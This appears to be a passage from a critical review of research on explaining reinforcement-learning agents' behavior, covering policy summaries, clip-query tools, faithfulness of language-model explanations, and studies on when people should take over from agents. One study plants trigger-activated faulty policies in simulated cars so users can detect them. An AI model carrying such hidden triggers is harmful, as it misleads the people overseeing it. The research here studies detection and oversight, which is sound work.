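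It is less clear that the videos produced the gain. People who saw only reward bars got them just for the action the car took, while people who saw bars and videos together also got bars for the alternative action. Comparing the two sets of bars might account for some or all of the improvement. A group that saw both sets without a video would have shown whether the videos helped.

It is also unclear how well either method worked alone. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, but whether that is true depends on how many answers people could choose from. Guessing would score 0.33 if people could also answer that a car had no preference, as in the earlier reward study, but 0.5 if they had only two choices, as in the sample question.

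An earlier experiment by Andrew Anderson and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps and reward bars in the same strategy game. According to Amitai and colleagues, only the two together significantly improved people's mental models, but Huber and colleagues report that reward bars alone also led to a significant improvement. In both accounts, saliency maps alone did not.

COViz changes only one action, which often makes no lasting difference, especially for an agent with continuous controls. A car that steers one degree further left can correct itself a moment later. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of alternative actions instead. COViz also shows the agent's second-best action, which may not be the one the viewer has in mind. For example, a passenger who wonders why the car didn't stop learns little from seeing it slow down slightly less.

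### Describing the policy in words

Clips, even with bars or alternative outcomes, leave viewers to work out the overall pattern for themselves. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model describe the pattern, and Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended the method to longer games. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent repeatedly. At each step, a rule-based program turns what the agent observes and does into text, such as "The agent is facing a locked door" and "move forward", and records it with the reward.
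2. Give this record to a language model, along with a description of the game and instructions to summarize how the agent behaves.
3. If the record is too long for the model, split it up, summarize each part and then summarize the summaries.
4. Generate several candidate summaries and use another model to measure how similar they are in meaning. Keep one at a middling distance from the average, because those closest to it tend to be too general and those furthest away dwell on details of particular games.

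The team summarized seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games, and two in Crafter, which resembles Minecraft. One MiniGrid agent had to find a key and unlock a door but could see only a small area around itself. According to its summary, it followed the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle. Another agent acted at random, and its behavior was described as unstructured in its summary. This is reassuring because a language model might well have invented a strategy.

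The record contains no Q-values, so the language model has to infer the agent's reasons from its behavior, much as a person watching clips does. The model has far more behavior to work from, with 50 games for each MiniGrid agent. One participant liked that the text explained why an agent turned at seemingly random corners. But "it follows the right-hand wall" describes a pattern in the agent's movements, and the network may not use any such rule to decide where to go.

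To check the summaries for errors, the team recruited six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning. They watched two minutes of video of an agent and wrote their own summaries, following the same instructions as the language model. The team then split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving half credit for partial matches. On average, the language model's summaries covered 84% of the experts' claims, and the experts supported 84% of the language model's claims. All the experts who judged one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path". Admoni and colleagues give this claim as a rare example of a hallucination.

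The 84% could be too low or too high. The experts had seen only two minutes of play, so they might have rejected true claims about rare behavior. They might also have accepted claims that merely sounded plausible, since they judged the language model's extra points after reading them. The figures come from GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

The team then tested whether the text helped people recognize an agent. Some of the 192 participants read written summaries and others watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Both groups matched each summary to one of three short videos of different agents. Both did better than chance, and they did not differ significantly for any agent (Admoni and colleagues give p-values of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). The study could have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't establish that text works as well as video. The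 three agents should also have been easy to tell apart, since one was efficient, one could see only nearby squares and one moved at random.

Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, warns that fluent explanations can give people a false sense of understanding. Admoni later worked with Amir and others to measure this problem in language models that explain their own decisions. They estimated which parts of the input influenced a model's decision and which influenced its explanation, then checked how well the two matched. They found that a model's accuracy was largely unrelated to this match, and that further training could improve the match without making the model worse at its task. Because the method compares a model's explanation with its own decision, it does not directly test a language model's summary of another agent.

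### Preference and understanding

After watching two minutes of an agent's play and seeing both a written and a video summary, people rated the text higher on all eight measures, including clarity and accuracy, and 75.5% said it was better for understanding the agent's behavior. But the text had not made them significantly better at recognizing agents. For the agent that could see only nearby squares, people who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers than people who had watched the video (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate.

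In the COViz studies, participants liked the most helpful explanation least. They answered far more questions correctly when COViz was combined with reward bars, but 53% ranked the combination last and 57% ranked COViz alone first. In the first study, the group that saw only clips had the lowest accuracy but the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. Similarly, reward bars improved people's answers about the highway cars without making them more satisfied or confident.

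People sometimes preferred the summaries that helped them understand the agents better. In the saliency study, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at identifying what mattered to the agents and more satisfied with the videos.

The evidence on understanding is narrow. Reward bars and COViz helped people judge which rewards an agent favored, but neither study asked them to choose the better agent or predict an action in a new situation. For example, someone might learn from a chart that a car expects a heavy penalty for collisions, but still not predict that it will ignore a ball in the road. The car may never have learned that a child often follows the ball.

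Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination of videos and bars overloaded people. One participant called it "too confusing", while another was "a lot more confused" by the two explanations separately. They suggest revealing the information in stages and letting users control how much they see at once.

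## Experiments on finding faults and deciding when to take over, and Amir's claims about trust and oversight

Someone who suspects that a car ignores balls in the road needs to see clips of that situation, which a ready-made summary may not include. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets users request specific clips. The user specifies how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between, watches the matching clips, and then refines the request.

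ASQ-IT needs only recordings of the agent at work and, unlike HIGHLIGHTS, doesn't depend on the agent's own Q-values.

### How a query finds a clip

Someone who knows the domain first defines yes-or-no properties of a state, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car". A program checks every recorded frame for these properties, and users select them from drop-down menus. The team chose menus after pilot studies in which people typed requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", which were too vague for a program to search for.

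The system translates the user's choices into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its operators include X ("in the next frame"), U ("until"), F ("at some point") and G ("throughout"). Suppose a user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind some car until it reaches lane 4. The formula is

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X (behind U lane 4)

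where ∧ means "and". Here is a short invented recording to search:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind a car? | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The program reads forward and keeps track of how much of the pattern it has matched. Frame 2 could start a clip, but in frame 3 the car is no longer behind another one, so that attempt fails. Frame 4 starts a new attempt, and frame 7 completes it. This forward pass finds where the clip ends but not where it begins, so the program then reads backwards from frame 7 until it reaches a frame that fits the start of the pattern, which is frame 4. The user sees frames 4 to 7, and the search resumes at frame 8. In the team's tests, a search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

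The highway menus allow 30,000 different queries, but a query can only find things that the agent did in the recordings and that the designers defined as properties. If a search for balls in the road finds nothing, the user can't tell whether the car avoids such streets or whether no ball ever appeared. Users of ASQ-IT also have to know what to ask, an objection Amir had raised to query tools in position papers. Amitai and colleagues suggest that people could watch HIGHLIGHTS clips first and use queries to follow up on what they notice.

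### Using queries to find faults

The team first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They analyzed the answers of 38 people, who matched queries to clips or to written descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. People did better than chance on all six and got about 90% right on four. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Picking the right query from four options is easier than composing one, so the study is stronger evidence that people can read queries than that they can write them. Participants most wanted to see critical situations, such as obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles. Amitai and colleagues say these are difficult or impossible to express in the system's logic.

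In the second study, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI looked for faults in two simulated cars. Each car drove normally until a trigger made it switch to a different policy. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

The first car switched to a policy that favored the top lane, and the students had to pick what triggered the switch from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users found the trigger, most of them as soon as they searched for it. The HIGHLIGHTS viewers had to wait for a relevant clip and mostly chose the trigger they had seen most often.

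The second car tried to hit other cars once it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. The students watched two clips of this, proposed triggers and then tested them. One ASQ-IT user searched for clips with both conditions, then with each alone, and concluded that the car needed both. A HIGHLIGHTS viewer who couldn't run such a test complained that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

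Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers. On a scale from 0 to 3, the ASQ-IT group's average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88 between the first guesses and the final answer, while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Amitai and colleagues call this a clear advantage, but the groups were too small for a significance test and started at different levels. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers had the correct trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users, so the ASQ-IT group had more room to improve and less room to decline.

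The task also suited ASQ-IT because the researchers built the second fault from two properties that users could select in the menus. A car that fails only in heavy rain would be much harder to diagnose if nobody had defined "rain" as a property.

Other researchers have also found that explanations can help people find a planted fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game states that would have changed the agent's action. Rachum and colleagues point out that nobody has compared explanation methods on the same set of faults. They plan to give an AI coding agent a series of broken agents to repair, with a different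 explanation method each time or none, and to score each method by how well the repaired agents perform. They have published the design but no results.

### Deciding when to take over

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this"*, studied how to help people decide when to take over from an agent. For example, a driver who takes over from a self-driving car too rarely leaves it to make mistakes, while one who takes over too often gets little use out of it. In their setup, an operator can stop the agent at any step, at a cost c, and act in its place for the next h steps. Neither the agent nor the operator learns during this process.

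Suppose taking over deducts 5 points. If the car is about to lose 30 points by driving past a rolling ball at full speed and the driver would lose only 2, taking over saves 23 points overall. On an empty road, where the driver would do only one point better than the car, taking over loses 4 points overall. The driver has to predict what the car will do and has no time to study an explanation of each decision, so Menkes and colleagues show people a summary beforehand.

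They argue that this summary shouldn't aim to convey the whole policy equally well. A car that changes lanes for no reason on an open road may do so often, but this gives the driver little reason to step in. They propose three ways to score a candidate summary, each based on what a program can learn from its clips. They test what the program has learned on recordings that the summary left out:

- **Uncertainty:** Train several neural networks to estimate the agent's Q-values from the summary alone, and several more from all the recordings. Divide the variance among the first group's estimates by the variance among the second group's, and average the result over the test situations. Lower is better.
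- **Error in the Q-values:** Take the average estimate of each group of networks, and square the difference between them. Lower is better.
- **Likelihood of the agent's actions:** Train a program to copy the actions in the summary, and average the logarithm of the probability it gives to each action the agent really took. Higher is better. A probability of 0.8 scores −0.22 and a probability of 0.1 scores −2.3, so confident mistakes are costly.

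None of the scores reflects the downsides of taking over or how well the operator would drive. The third score averages over all the test situations, so common but unimportant ones count heavily, a problem Menkes and colleagues had warned about. It also relies on the assumption that people learn by copying, and the earlier study of simulated learners found only partial support for this assumption.

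There are too many possible summaries to score them all, since even choosing 5 recordings from 1,000 gives more than eight trillion combinations. The team therefore used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of clips and scores them. In each round, it keeps some of the best sets, makes new ones by mixing clips from two good sets, and adds a few random ones.

In a pilot study, people watched a summary of an agent and then tried to pick that agent out of several. Collisions strongly influenced their answers. If the summary contained a crash, people tended to pick an agent that crashed, even if its speed and lane changes didn't match. A program that scores clips by how well they predict the agent's actions doesn't have this bias, so the summary it scores highest could still mislead a person.

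The main study had 160 participants and tested only the third score. The researchers built a car that drove well in three of the four lanes but only accelerated, or only braked, in the leftmost one. Each participant saw a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score. They then saw ten pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the one in each pair where they would take over. Five pairs had a correct answer, because in one scene the car was about to make a mistake. People who saw a high-scoring summary chose better than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

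The study had no group without a summary, so the good summaries may have helped people or the bad ones may have misled them. It also used only one driving simulator with one planted fault, which depended only on the lane. Participants had to take over in one of the two scenes, whereas a real driver first has to notice that something may be wrong and decide whether to act. They faced no penalty for taking over, so the study didn't test whether a summary prevents needless take-overs.

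Solomon and colleagues tested something closer to a real decision about control. After five rounds of correcting their agent, participants chose whether to play the next game themselves or have the agent play it, and their bonus depended on the score. People who had compared policies on the board with the largest difference handed over control more often than those who had seen a random board (p = 0.02, one-sided). More delegation isn't necessarily better, but in the largest-difference group, people who delegated had better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006), a difference not found in the other groups. This is some of the best evidence that one of Amir's methods can produce appropriate trust, although whether people should delegate also depends on their own skill at the game.

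### From more trust to appropriate trust

Amir's published claims about trust have become more careful. The 2018 HIGHLIGHTS paper suggested that understanding an agent could increase people's trust in it, though in its experiments confidence often didn't match accuracy. By 2021, Amir and her co-authors were measuring appropriate trust by people's choices between agents. The take-over paper hypothesizes that explanations can increase "appropriate trust" and so help people intervene at the right times. Solomon and colleagues warn that people overtrust automated systems and tend to assume that an update is an improvement.

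The 2025 ASQ-IT paper describes interactive explanations as a way of "increasing trust while reducing over-reliance". It cites earlier work suggesting that interaction reduces over-reliance, but participants in its own studies weren't asked to rely on an agent. Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight ASQ-IT users justifiably adjusted their confidence, but so did four of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers.

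CONVEY's report for January 2023 to June 2025, published by the European Commission, predicts that agents will take on more tasks, and more complex ones, making explanations of their behavior "crucial". It also predicts that regulators will eventually require such explanations. According to the report, large language models make explanation harder because they are highly complex and often proprietary. The project is also exploring ways to use these models to let people ask about an agent in ordinary language.

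In *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (2023), Amitai also predicted that explanations would become legally necessary, citing the European Union's data protection rules, which refer to an explanation of "the decision reached". That phrase concerns a single decision, so such a rule wouldn't necessarily require a summary of an agent's whole policy.

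The CONVEY report and the papers on ASQ-IT and take-overs contain no statement by Amir on catastrophic risks from AI.

### Evidence from other groups

In the take-over paper, Menkes and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Gagan Bansal and co-authors that explaining an AI's recommendations did not always help people make better use of it. An earlier study by Bansal's group found that people who understood when the AI made mistakes could work with it better. Menkes and colleagues respond by describing the agent's overall behavior in advance instead of justifying each recommendation. This is reasonable, but their experiment can't show that it works, because every participant saw a summary.

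In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to work out which of four goals a Pacman agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
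| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video beat chance for all four goals. Towers had helped to develop it, so this isn't an independent test of that method, and the study didn't include any of Amir's methods. But the result supports showing people what an agent does, and the poor performance of saliency maps agrees with what Huber and colleagues found. The chart of expected rewards did much worse than the reward bars in Amir's studies. One likely reason is that it showed when the agent expected rewards but didn't separate them by type. The chart mainly helped people recognize an agent that was trying to lose a life, because that agent's rewards were negative.

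People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although it barely helped them. When they were very confident in an answer based on that sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. An explanation like this could increase trust without making that trust more appropriate. But ratings are still common in the field. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, measured trust by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves".

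Explanations during a task have had less success. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people cook with an agent in the game Overcooked. Some received text or spoken messages about what the agent was doing, such as fetching an onion. The messages did not significantly improve the team's performance, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Spoken messages also made people feel less of a bond with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha think speech led people to expect a partner, while the agent only reacted to the current situation. These results fit Menkes and colleagues' argument that people have little time for explanations while an agent is acting, but they don't show that a summary beforehand would work better.

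Two other results are more favorable to Amir's approach. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people predicted the behavior of a team of agents better when answers to specific queries included how the agents depended on one another than when the answers covered each agent separately. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people made better decisions with an AI's advice when they were shown similar examples, but not when they were shown saliency maps. Clips of an agent are also examples, although Chen's participants judged single cases, not behavior over time.

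In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also used its explanations more often, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.26) and doesn't show which causes which. People who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the system less. Some participants also took logical errors in the explanations as a sign that the system's advice was unreliable.
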